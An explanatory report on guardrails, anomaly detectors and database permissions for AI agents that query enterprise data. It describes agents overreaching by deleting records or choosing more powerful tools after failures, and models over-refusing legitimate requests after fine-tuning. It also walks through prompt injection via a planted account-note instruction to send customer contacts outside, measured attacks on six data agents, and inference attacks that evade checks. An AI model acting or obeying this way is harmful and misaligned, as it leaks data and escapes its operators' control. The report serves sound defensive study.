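# Anomaly detection and real-time adaptation of guardrails for AI agents that query enterprise data

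## How a data agent works and where it can be watched

A data agent is an AI agent, built on a large language model, that answers requests by querying an organisation's databases, documents or business applications. An employee types a question in ordinary language, and the agent works out which data it needs, fetches them and writes an answer. This is useful in a large company, where the right data can be hard to find. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, on which finding the right table can take an analyst a long time.

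An agent with that much access can also read or do something it should not. Companies therefore surround it with guardrails, which are checks outside the agent that allow, block, hold or report its inputs, actions or outputs. Many guardrails apply fixed rules. Others use anomaly detection, which compares new behaviour with a baseline (a learned description of normal behaviour) and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. An adaptive guardrail updates its rules, memory or model weights after release, based on what it observes.

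### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a sales analyst asks a data agent how fourth-quarter sales in the northern region compare with last year's, and what explains the change. Snowflake, which sells cloud data warehouses, follows a similar question ("How are Q4 sales trending?") through its own product. The product's documentation, *Cortex Agents*, describes a loop in which the agent plans, uses tools, reflects on the results, and then either repeats the loop or responds.

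In the analyst's case, the model first splits the question into a comparison, which needs figures from a database, and an explanation, which is probably in documents. It then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, to add up orders by month and customer for both years. The database runs the query and returns rows showing that sales have fallen and that three customers account for nearly all of the fall. To find out why, the agent searches the account notes that the sales staff keep in a separate application. It finds that two of the customers postponed their orders and the third went to a competitor, and then writes its answer.

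Each action an agent takes on an outside system is a tool call, which has a tool name, arguments and a response. A database query is one kind of tool call. The analyst's session contains two tool calls. A session's trace, which some researchers call a trajectory, is the ordered record of its tool calls, along with the prompts and outputs if the log keeps them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trace as $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$, where each step $s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t)$ consists of the tool's name, its arguments and the observation it returned.

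Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's instructions include descriptions of the available tools, the model picks a tool and produces a structured call, and a separate server runs the tool and returns the result. Because the model only produces text and other software accesses the database, a guardrail can intervene before a call is carried out.

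### Five places for a check

| Place | What a check can read there | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The analyst's question and identity | Everything the agent does afterwards, including the account notes it reads |
| Query | The SQL text before it runs: tables, columns, filters, read or write | The rows that will come back |
| Database | The account running the query, the tables touched, the rows returned | The question behind the query, and calls to other systems |
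| Tool gateway (software through which tool calls pass) | Each call's tool name, arguments and response, across systems | Calls that bypass the gateway, and usually the model's plan |
| Log | The session in order, as far as the log records it | Whatever the log omits or conceals |

In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. If a coordinating agent passed the analyst's question to a second agent that writes the SQL, neither guardrail would check the query. The documentation recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

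The system described in *AgentNLQ* (2026) turns questions into SQL and refuses any statement that would modify the database (insert, update, delete, drop and several others). The tool that runs its queries also has a configurable row limit. These checks would still allow a read-only query for customers' private telephone numbers if the result stayed within the limit. The database can refuse that query if the analyst doesn't have permission to read the column. Xu and colleagues write that users of OpenAI's in-house agent can query only the tables they already have permission to access.

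The log gives the widest view of the agent's work. Snowflake's *Monitor Cortex Agent requests* says the log records details including planning, tool execution, SQL execution and the inputs and outputs of each step. A role without a special privilege gets only metadata, such as tool names, response times and error severity. A detector running under that role could establish that the analyst's session searched the account notes, but not what text the search returned. Snowflake also uses "trace" for a single question and its answer, and "thread" for the whole conversation, so an alarm rate "per trace" can mean two different things.

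### Prompt injection, misuse and overreach

In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. For example, one of the three customers might have sent an email with a line asking AI systems to collect the company's customer contacts and send them to an outside address, and a salesperson might have pasted that email into the account notes. The analyst's question and the first query would be harmless, but the second tool's response would contain the injected instructions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) describes how an injection can change the agent's goal, and through it the agent's plan and choice of tools, with effects that may surface only many steps later. Of the 85 papers it reviewed, about two thirds dealt with the agent's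 inputs and 4.7% with the agent's actions.

Databases can contain hidden instructions, just as documents can. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) treats any database that other people can modify as an insecure source, and proposes that generated code, rather than the model, should process what a query returns. This keeps hidden instructions away from the model that writes the code, but it also prevents the agent from choosing its next step based on a query's result. An agent built this way could not have read the sales figures, noticed the three customers and gone looking for a reason.

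In misuse, the user causes the problem. The analyst might ask for colleagues' salaries, or for the full customer list a week before leaving for a rival. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, ran 21 questions from four access roles through two agents on synthetic data. The agent that only translated each question into a query and ran it committed seven policy violations. The other agent, which had policy checks outside the model among other added stages, committed none. The test was very small, and the first agent had no access check that could refuse a request, so the result mostly confirms that a model will not check access on its own.

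An agent overreaches when it goes beyond its task or authority without anyone telling it to, which can happen even when the user is honest and the agent has read no hostile text. For example, an agent adding up orders for the northern region might find duplicates and delete them to make the totals come out right. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models took initiative that the user had not intended, and the examples it gives include attempted migrations against a production database. These examples come from software engineering rather than business analysis, but a migration would affect the database the same way in either setting.

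A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request has a fair chance of catching injection and overreach, because in both the agent does something the user didn't ask for. It has little chance of catching misuse, where the agent does what the user asked, as when the departing analyst requests the customer list and the agent delivers it.

### Unusual and harmful behaviour

Anomaly detection can find only behavior that departs from the baseline, and such departures are a poor indicator of harm. At the end of the financial year, an analyst may have a legitimate need for tables that nobody in sales has opened for eleven months, and the session will look unusual. If an analyst exports the customer list every Monday for a mailing and keeps a copy on the last Monday, the detector will miss it because that session is identical to the previous fifty.

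Data agents make this worse because their ordinary work is irregular. OpenAI's agent doesn't follow a fixed script. When a query returns zero rows because of a bad join, the agent investigates, rewrites the query and tries again. When the user lacks access to a table, it may fall back on other datasets the user is allowed to read. A person probing a database to find its limits would leave a similar record of failed queries and workarounds.

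Abbasi and colleagues measured how often such lookalikes trigger false alarms in a synthetic benchmark. One of their detectors, a simple statistical model that uses tool counts and features such as session length, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

The word "anomaly" has a second, potentially misleading meaning in this literature. Wang and colleagues define an anomaly in an agent system as anything that interrupts a task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively. By that definition, a crashed query is an anomaly, but a session that answers the analyst correctly while leaking the contact list may not be.

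### Checks before the action and checks after it

An inline check must finish before the action runs, so it can prevent harm, but it makes the user wait at every step it covers. A check that takes half a second adds six seconds to a session of twelve tool calls. An asynchronous check reads the logs while or after the action runs. It adds no delay and allows slower analysis of the whole session, but it cannot stop the action it examines. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system. It scores finished sessions, so its detection rate counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not actions prevented. A late alarm may be enough for a deleted row, because a backup can restore it, but a company cannot take back a contact list that has already been sent outside.

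In OpenAI's toolkit, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent by default. This hides the delay from the check, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. Developers can switch to blocking mode, in which the agent waits for the check to finish. An inline check also needs a rule for what happens if the check itself fails. For security-sensitive work, OpenAI advises failing closed, so that an action does not run if its review times out.

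The slowest inline check is human approval, in which the agent pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites this figure in support of its automated alternative, and concedes that most of those prompts probably concern safe commands. Even so, people who approve nearly every prompt may stop reading them closely.

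### How many alarms are real

Whether a detector is usable depends heavily on how rare bad sessions are. Call their share of all sessions $p$. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is then

$$\frac{TPR \cdot p}{TPR \cdot p + FPR \cdot (1-p)}$$

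Suppose one in 1,000 sessions at a company is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

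This is often hard to see in published results because the test sets contain far too many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. AUROC, a common summary score, doesn't show it either, because the rarity of attacks does not affect the score. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The detector that struggled with hard negatives has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. Yet at its chosen threshold, with 2% of sessions under attack, only 7.6% of its alarms are real, or 12.2 false alarms for each true one. With one attack in 1,000 sessions, 0.4% are real. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% attack rate, it is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary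 and 3.9% if all of them are hard negatives.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same effect for a detector of failed tasks. In its pooled test runs, 87% of tasks had failed, and precision was about 0.97 or higher. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of tasks failed and to 0.06 if 1% failed. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

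An alarm with a 1.8% chance of being right still has some use, because the flagged session is almost 18 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. That justifies a second look at the session, but not cutting the analyst off. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to flagged sessions, would raise the chance that an alarm is right to about 24% and still catch 81 of the 100 bad sessions, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. But two detectors that read the same trace will tend to flag the same odd but harmless sessions.

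A check's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool call or per session. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, and flags a whole session if any call in it is flagged. If the errors are independent, a harmless session of twenty calls has an 18% chance of being flagged.

### How a guardrail revises its rules

With so many false alarms, companies have a reason to let a guardrail adjust after errors. Suppose a rule holds every session that combines the orders table with the account notes, because the baseline contains few such sessions, and the analyst's question triggers the rule. An adaptive guardrail then goes through four steps.

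1. Observe. The system records the session, the rule that held it and what followed, for instance that a supervisor released it.
2. Judge. A person, a second model or a later event, such as a confirmed leak, settles whether the hold was right.
3. Change the rule. The system might exempt the sales team, store the case in memory as an example, or retrain the detector.
4. Apply it. The new version governs later sessions, ideally after a trial on old traces.

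Wang and colleagues divide the running of agent systems into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. Their cycle resembles the loop above, but it repairs the agent so that tasks succeed, rather than repairing the check. An OpenAI guide to agent governance describes a closer match, in which deliberate attacks go through the same pipeline as users' queries and the results of both are used to tune the policy. Real attacks are so rare that ordinary traffic alone would give a guardrail very few examples of what to block.

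The loop can go wrong by making the revised rule too permissive or too restrictive. For example, the exemption for the sales team could also cover the next session in which an account note carries a hidden instruction. Or, after one real injection, the guardrail could bar the agent from reading any account notes, leaving the analyst able to see that sales fell but not why. Blocking or refusing legitimate requests in this way is called over-refusal.

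Users complain quickly when a guardrail wrongly blocks their work, but they can't report a leak they haven't noticed. A guardrail that learns mainly from complaints will therefore gradually become more permissive. Learning from alarms would make it more restrictive. If the detector in the worked example added a prohibition after every alarm, about 98 in 100 of its new prohibitions would be based on harmless sessions.

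Much therefore depends on the write gate, the test that an observation or proposed rule must pass before it changes the guardrail. OpenAI's in-house data agent has a simple write gate for its memory, which stores corrections about data, not security rules. The agent proposes something it has learned, and the user decides whether to save it, for personal use or for everyone. A weak gate lets honest mistakes through and makes poisoning easier, in which someone influences the data or feedback that a detector or guardrail learns from so that it learns the wrong thing.

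## Fixed limits on database access and what they leave to detect

A database permission needs no write gate because it doesn't change with use. It stays as an administrator set it, so an attacker can't retrain it with misleading examples. It also works without recognising an attack. If the sales analyst's account has no right to read the salary table, the agent can't reveal salaries from it, whether the analyst asked for them, an instruction hidden in an account note prompted the request, or the agent went beyond its task.

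The best argument for setting permissions before building a detector is that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security company Concentric AI, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*. Controls on the model's behaviour, he argues, reduce bad outcomes but never eliminate them. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, also call access control the primary control, because it limits exposure before any leak can occur.

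Such limits are based on the principle of least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as giving an entity only the privileges it needs for its stated function. An administrator can work out what a payroll program needs because its function is fixed, but an agent's function changes with every question, and the person asking may know nothing about security. Companies therefore tend to set limits for a role or an account and accept that most questions will need less access than the limits allow.

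### Limits that a database can enforce

The simplest limit is a read-only account, which can select rows but not insert, change or delete them. *AgentNLQ* gets a similar effect by inspecting the SQL text, but a read-only account also blocks writes that the inspection misses. An agent using such an account could not delete duplicate orders, but it could still email the customer list to someone if it had an email tool, because sending an email doesn't write to the database.

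Finer permissions cover particular columns and operations. Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, write the policy for a role $r$ as a set $\Pi_r$ of triples, each consisting of a table, a column and an operation. A query $Y$ requires its own set of triples, $\mathrm{Perm}(Y)$, and the role may run the query only if

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Y) \subseteq \Pi_r$$

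Columns also count if the query uses them only to filter, join or sort, so the analyst can't get around a ban on the salary column by asking for the names of everyone who earns more than 60,000.

Row-level security restricts which rows of a table a user can see. According to *Compliance in Databases* (2026), PostgreSQL and SQL Server automatically add the policy's conditions to the plan for each query. If the agent runs `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders` for an analyst who covers only the north, the database in effect runs `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'north'`. The database applies this restriction even if the model omits it or rewords the query.

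Fixed limits on database access depend on the account the agent uses. Many data agents connect through one shared account that can read far more than most of their users may (Wang, Wang et al., *Data Agents Under Attack*, 2026). The database then applies that account's permissions to everyone, so an analyst can read a restricted table by asking the agent for it. Running each query under the user's own identity closes this gap, but it still lets the agent read everything the user may read. For a finance director, that includes a lot of data, even when the question needs only two tables.

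A cap on returned rows limits how much data one query can take from the database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the amount of output returned to the model among the things least privilege should restrict. With a cap of 1,000 rows per query, the departing analyst couldn't export 50,000 customers in one query, but could still do it in fifty unless the daily total was also capped.

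A company can require approval for agents that have to change data. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a graded version in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. Read-only queries within an approved scope run automatically, writes may need a person's approval, and the system can block destructive actions. However, the approver has to understand the SQL. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) found that telling a model about a database's integrity rules led it to write more checks, but also much more complex SQL. In the most extreme trial, the generated statement locked seven of the eight tables to insert one row. The paper concludes that the database should enforce such rules itself, which would also reduce the damage a hurried approval could do.

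### Stating the rules in the prompt

A developer could instead describe the permissions in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Fei and colleagues tested how well this works. They took three public collections of database questions, used a language model to invent plausible job roles for the 53 databases, and had four annotators check the roles. They then gave thirteen models questions with a role and its policy, and each model had to write a permitted query or refuse.

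GPT-5 broke the policy in 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of cases on the three collections. Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B, a small model specialised in writing SQL, broke it in 48.7%, 65.1% and 82.0%. These rates probably overstate the problem in an ordinary office, because the role had no right to make between 47% and 76% of the test requests. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even GPT-5's best result is about one violation in 38 requests, which is far too many for salaries or medical records.

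Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model did not stop the violations. On one collection, GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8% when the prompt described only what the role could use. In about two thirds of the additional violations, the model used permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused, so the user got a wrong answer but no forbidden data. In the rest, it correctly guessed the names of forbidden columns, and only a check in the database would have stopped those queries.

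Fine-tuning on examples of permitted and forbidden requests helped more. It reduced one open model's violation rate on similar questions from 50% to under 6%. But the model also began to refuse legitimate requests, which it had never done before, and these refusals made up 20% of all cases.

### An SQL agent in which no model reads the data

Permissions can't protect the agent from hidden instructions in data that the user is allowed to read. The analyst is allowed to read the account notes, including the one where the customer planted an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* addresses this by changing what reads the data. Its case study is an agent that writes SQL, analyses the results with Python, and repeats both steps until it judges the answer sufficient. The attacker may control the question or the contents of the database.

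In the paper's general code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives, and that program may then pass text to other models that have no access to tools. The version for the SQL agent is stricter, because only generated code handles the query results. For the analyst's question, the model would write a query that totals orders by month and customer, and Python code that compares the two years and draws a chart. The analyst would then see the chart without the rows or the chart being passed to a model.

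The paper claims that the pattern would then keep an instruction hidden in an order's comment field from ever reaching a model. The user's question still reaches the model, so a malicious user can still get it to write harmful code. The paper therefore adds a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the code needs, so the code can't alter production systems or send data to an outside server.

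The paper warns that information can leak through the analysis and the charts even with both measures in place. One of its sample requests is for the distribution of salaries in a department. If the department has one employee, the chart shows that person's salary. Planted data can still distort the answer, since a fake order would raise the northern total even if no model read it. The case study is a design analysis, not an experiment, so it does not measure how often such an agent answers correctly when it cannot see its own results.

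### Attacks on six data agents

*Data Agents Under Attack* provides measurements from tests of four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, LAMBDA and DeepAnalyze) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational analytics agent. The attacker was either an outsider who could place data where the agent would read it or an employee who could ask the agent questions. Neither could alter the model, the system's code or its policies.

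The study identifies eight classes of vulnerability. Two concern evidence. Agents have no rule for choosing between conflicting sources, and they don't check where content came from. Three concern resource use. A single query can use enormous resources, a chain of queries that each use few resources can go on without end, and an agent can loop while trying to reconcile SQL and Python results that differ only because the two languages divide whole numbers differently. The other three concern policy. An agent can lose track of its rules as a long session fills its context, a shared account can give it too much access, and no control adds up what a series of permitted queries discloses.

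The study derived fourteen kinds of attack from these classes, with 25 test cases for each. Some hijack the agent, some mislead it into reporting a false figure, and some drain computing resources. A hijack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, a misleading attack if the reported figure came within 10% of the attacker's target, and a drain attack if it used more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless request. The table shows the success rates for eight of the fourteen.

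| Kind of attack | Open-source agents, lowest to highest | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in the data | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| Policy forgotten in a long session | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
| Forged claim to wider access | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Protected records rebuilt from permitted queries that the attacker chooses | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Protected records rebuilt from permitted queries that the agent chooses | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |
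| False rule in a text document | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| One very expensive query | 4–60% | 24% | 12% |
| Search with many worthless branches | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |

The commercial services resisted hijacking much better than false evidence. On Databricks, only one of 150 hijack tests succeeded, but a false rule in a document worked in 20 of 25. Permissions do little to stop this attack, because the user is allowed to read both the document and the table it contradicts. With only 25 tests of each kind, an attack that works 11% of the time would still score 0% about once in twenty. The commercial services don't expose token counts, so their drain results are harder to compare. The zeros at the low end of the open-source range are largely due to DataInterpreter, which often failed to connect to the database.

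The study did not test any added defences, so its evidence on defences comes from protections the agents already had. DB-GPT runs generated code in a sandbox. Planted code succeeded against it in 68% of tests, the highest rate of the four open-source agents, but the effects did not escape to the host machine in any of its 150 hijack tests. On the other three agents, the effects escaped to the host machine, the network or files outside the workspace in between 2.7% and 9.3% of hijack tests. A sandbox evidently limits the damage without making attacks less likely to succeed.

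Databricks' agent often cited a policy when it refused, and the study concludes that agents should keep such instructions in view throughout the session. That is plausible, but the test also ran under Databricks' data permissions, and nobody switched off either protection to see which one mattered. Changing the model gave mixed results. When GPT-5.2 replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 inside DB-GPT, the success rate fell from 68% to 16% for planted code but rose from 24% to 48% for planted SQL.

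A read-only account doesn't prevent attacks that provoke a single query requiring a huge amount of computation. On LAMBDA, these attacks took on average 46 times as long as a harmless request, and eight of them ran past the 30-minute limit. In one case, the agent tried to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another. A row cap wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a query can do all that work and return a single number. A limit on each query's running time would have helped, and it needs no learning either.

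### Permitted queries that add up to a leak

Time limits and sandboxes don't stop an attack in which every query takes little compute and is allowed. *Data Agents Under Attack* gives the example of a tax database in which one region has a single taxpayer. The attacker asks for the total tax across all regions, then for the total without that region, and subtracts to find that taxpayer's tax.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent this. Suppose a company lets analysts see the average salary of any group of five or more people, but nobody's individual salary. The average for a team of eight is 52,000. The average for the seven who joined before March is 50,000. If $\bar{x}_n$ is the average for $n$ people, the missing person's salary is

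$$x = n\,\bar{x}_n - (n-1)\,\bar{x}_{n-1} = 8 \times 52{,}000 - 7 \times 50{,}000 = 66{,}000$$

Both queries satisfy the rule, and together they reveal what it was meant to protect.

Users can infer restricted data in many ways. Fei and colleagues note that someone who can't see the salary column may be able to work it out from hourly wages and hours worked. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists several other tactics, such as shifting a filter's boundary slightly to see how the result changes and hiding the revealing queries among many harmless ones. The information needed can also be spread across several agents, a problem that *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls compositional privacy leakage. For instance, if one agent can match customer numbers to names and another can match the same numbers to products, their combined answers link names to products.

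In the six-agent study, this kind of attack succeeded in 8% to 44% of tests on the open-source agents when the attacker chose the queries. The tests also exploited shared accounts with too much access, so the figures don't show how much of this success came from combining permitted queries alone.

Fixed rules can catch some harmful combinations. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that issues a short-lived token for each tool call unless the call would complete a forbidden combination within the session. The system can also check where an argument came from, so it can reject a payment recipient whose details came from a document the agent had read. A similar check could stop the agent from sending the contact list to the address in the planted email. But someone has to list the forbidden combinations in advance, and a database with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs of columns, plus all the larger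 groups. A user can also evade the check on combinations by spreading the queries over several sessions.

Lahjouji and Colaco likewise find that access control covers neither compositional leakage nor inference across a session. In their survey, only information-flow control covers both, but they rate it as still emerging for agents. It labels data and tracks those labels through later steps.

That leaves many hard cases for a detector. To explain the fall in sales, the honest analyst might well ask for the northern total with and without the three customers. Those two queries have the same form as the attack on the tax database. Even a detector with a learned profile of the analyst's usual queries might not flag either pair, so it also needs to be told which values the company wants to protect.

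Good permissions can also make a detector's alarms less reliable. In the earlier example, 100 sessions in 100,000 were bad and about 1.8% of alarms were real. If permissions stopped half of the bad sessions, the same detector would catch 45 of the remaining 50 and still raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be real. The company would be safer, but its reviewers would find fewer bad sessions in each day's queue.

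Refused queries are an unreliable signal for a detector because honest agents produce them too. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between a sufficient tool and a more powerful one. Most of them sometimes chose the more powerful tool, and they did so much more often after a tool had failed. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying something broader may therefore look like an intruder when it is only trying to finish its task.

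### What tight limits cost

When a database refuses a query, it protects the data but leaves the user's question unanswered. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a sales analyst asks which departments bring in the most revenue per employee. The analyst's role allows access to the sales table but not to employees' departments, so the database rejects the query. The agent may then retry several times, give up, or miss a different query that would have answered the question with permitted data.

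Filtering rows silently can be worse, because the user gets an answer and no warning. If two northern customers moved to another sales team in September and row-level security then hid their orders from the analyst, the agent would report a fall in sales that never happened. Ahmed argues that when a question covers both permitted and forbidden data, the agent should refuse, ask the user to narrow the question, or answer from the permitted part and explain what is missing. In his small test, the agent without policy checks gave eight confidently wrong answers and the one with them gave none. On the questions both agents answered, each was right 90% of the time.

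Requiring human approval can do more harm than it prevents. Assaraf told Help Net Security that requiring a person to approve every action on a production system was the guardrail that became too aggressive fastest, and that it left agents nearly useless during incidents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for measuring them. Without these figures, administrators hear mostly from people whose work the limits have blocked. Each exception they grant in response lets the agent read more data, which a detector then has to monitor.

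## Profiles of normal database queries

The departing analyst needs the customer list for work, so permissions can't stop the analyst from copying it. To detect the copying, a company has to distinguish between permitted queries. Database researchers worked on this problem long before data agents existed, because employees could already misuse legitimate access. *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases* (Kamra, Terzi and Bertino, 2007) describes a detector that learns from the database's log what each group of users normally asks for, and raises an alarm when a query doesn't fit. Later work used this version of the approach as its benchmark. An earlier conference paper, *Intrusion Detection in RBAC-administered Databases* by Bertino, Kamra and colleagues, covered only databases with known roles and ignored the conditions in a query.

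The check is inline, and a separate component decides whether to alert an administrator, drop the query, disconnect the user or disable the role. If the query looks normal, the system adds it to the profile, which gives an attacker a way to shift the baseline.

### Turning a query into a record

Kamra and colleagues reduce each query to five fields: the command, the tables and columns it returns, and the tables and columns in its conditions. Suppose a small sales database has two tables:

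- `customers`: customer_id, name, region, phone
- `orders`: order_id, customer_id, order_date, amount

The sales analyst's agent wants the orders of northern customers and writes:

```sql
SELECT customers.name, orders.amount
FROM customers, orders
WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
  AND customers.region = 'north'
```

The method offers three levels of detail. The coarse record only counts tables and columns, the medium record counts columns for each table, and the fine record has a 1 or 0 for every column in the database, in the order listed above.

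| Field | Coarse | Medium (customers, orders) | Fine (customers; orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | SELECT | SELECT | SELECT |
| Tables returned | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Columns returned | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 1 0 0; 0 0 0 1 |
| Tables in conditions | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Columns in conditions | 3 | 2, 1 | 1 0 1 0; 0 1 0 0 |

None of the records includes the value `'north'`, so the same query for the south produces the same record. The records also omit functions such as `SUM`, so the detector may be unable to distinguish a query that returns every order's amount from one that returns only the total.

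### Profiles when roles are known

If the log gives the role behind each query, the method trains a naive Bayes classifier, which predicts the role most likely to have issued a query with features $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r}\; p(r)\prod_{i} p(a_i \mid r)$$

Here $p(r)$ is the role's share of past queries and $p(a_i \mid r)$ is how often feature $a_i$ occurs in that role's queries. The formula treats the features as independent within a role. They rarely are, but this assumption reduces training to counting. If the predicted role differs from the user's actual role, the detector raises an alarm.

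Suppose the log holds 800 queries from sales and 200 from payroll. The salary column appears in 150 payroll queries and in no sales query. A plain count would give sales a probability of zero, and no other feature could ever outweigh that. The method therefore mixes in the column's overall frequency, 15%, as if it had seen 100 extra queries for each role:

$$p(\text{salary}\mid\text{sales}) = \frac{0 + 100 \times 0.15}{800 + 100} \approx 0.017 \qquad p(\text{salary}\mid\text{payroll}) = \frac{150 + 100 \times 0.15}{200 + 100} = 0.55$$

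Multiplying by the roles' shares gives 0.013 for sales and 0.11 for payroll. On this feature alone, payroll is about eight times as likely as sales, so a salary query from a sales account would raise an alarm.

The detector flags queries that fit another role better, so a completely new query may pass. For a column that nobody has used before, the method sets the probability to one divided by the number of the role's queries. The scores for sales (0.8 × 1/800) and payroll (0.2 × 1/200) are then both 0.001, so the outcome depends on the rest of the query.

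Kamra and colleagues tested the classifier on 8,368 real queries to a database with 130 tables and 1,201 columns. The log didn't include roles, so they treated each of the eight applications that sent the queries as a role. They created anomalies by assigning the wrong role to normal queries. The classifier missed only 2.4% to 2.6% of these anomalies, depending on the level of detail, but it also flagged 17.1% to 19.2% of the normal queries. Kamra and colleagues call this high false positive rate a concern. If one query in 1,000 were anomalous, only about 0.6% of the flagged queries would be anomalous, even at the lowest false positive rate.

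The test measured how well the classifier could tell eight applications apart, not how well it could recognise theft. The classifier would have accepted a harmful query sent from an application's own account in that application's usual form.

### Profiles when roles are unknown

Without roles, the method groups similar queries into clusters, for example with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each record to the nearest cluster centre and recalculates the centres. It links each user to the cluster that contains most of their past queries. The same classifier as before can then classify new queries, using clusters in place of roles.

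The alternative is to flag queries that lie at an unusual distance from the centre of the user's cluster. Let $d$ be the query's distance, $\tilde d$ the median distance in the cluster, and MAD the median of the absolute deviations from $\tilde d$. The method flags the query if

$$\left|\frac{0.6745\,(d - \tilde d)}{\mathrm{MAD}}\right| > 1.5$$

With a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, a query at distance 4 scores 2.7 and raises an alarm. A query at distance 0, exactly at the centre, does too, because the test also flags unusually typical queries. The threshold is fairly low, and about 13% of ordinary queries would exceed it if the distances followed a normal distribution.

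Kamra and colleagues tested both versions on synthetic data only. The classifier with k-means clusters produced very few false alarms, but the outlier test did poorly, probably because the anomalies were again normal queries with the wrong user attached, so they resembled queries that many other people made. When the researchers drew the anomalies from a different distribution, the outlier test missed fewer of them as normal use became more concentrated on particular tables. The test can therefore help detect strange queries, but a thief can steal the customer list with an ordinary query.

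### What the returned data add

Kamra and colleagues planned to add the values in a query's conditions and the amount of data it accesses. *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* (Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2010) profiles the returned rows instead of the query. Each profile contains the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of every numeric column, and the number of values and distinct values in every other column.

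They compared this with Kamra's records on a working database for graduate admissions. To imitate data harvesting, they made small changes to normal queries, such as replacing `AND` with `OR`. This can make a query return far more rows without changing Kamra's record of it. One detector measured a query's overall distance from normal ones. The other checked each statistic separately and flagged values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

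| What the detector reads | Overall distance: caught / false positives | Separate statistics: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Query text, medium record | 26.4% / 11.8% | 17.6% / 4.8% |
| All returned rows | 83.9% / 10.5% | 87% / 22.6% |
| First 20 rows | 12% / 3.9% | 87% / 26% |
| First 5 rows | 6.4% / 2.6% | 12.9% / 23.8% |

The returned rows clearly carried more information about this kind of attack than the query text did. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only thirty-odd harvesting queries, and the researchers designed those queries to leave the text almost unchanged. In a separate test for queries from the wrong role, the query text also worked well, reaching about 96% in the best cases.

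A detector that needs only the first 20 rows can stop a query before the rest leave the database. Using only the first rows worked just for the detector that checked statistics separately. Many of the queries sorted their results, so the first rows weren't representative, and this distorted the overall distance much more than it distorted the separate statistics. Both detectors still produced too many false alarms for routine use, which Mathew and colleagues acknowledge for the more sensitive one.

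### One account for many people

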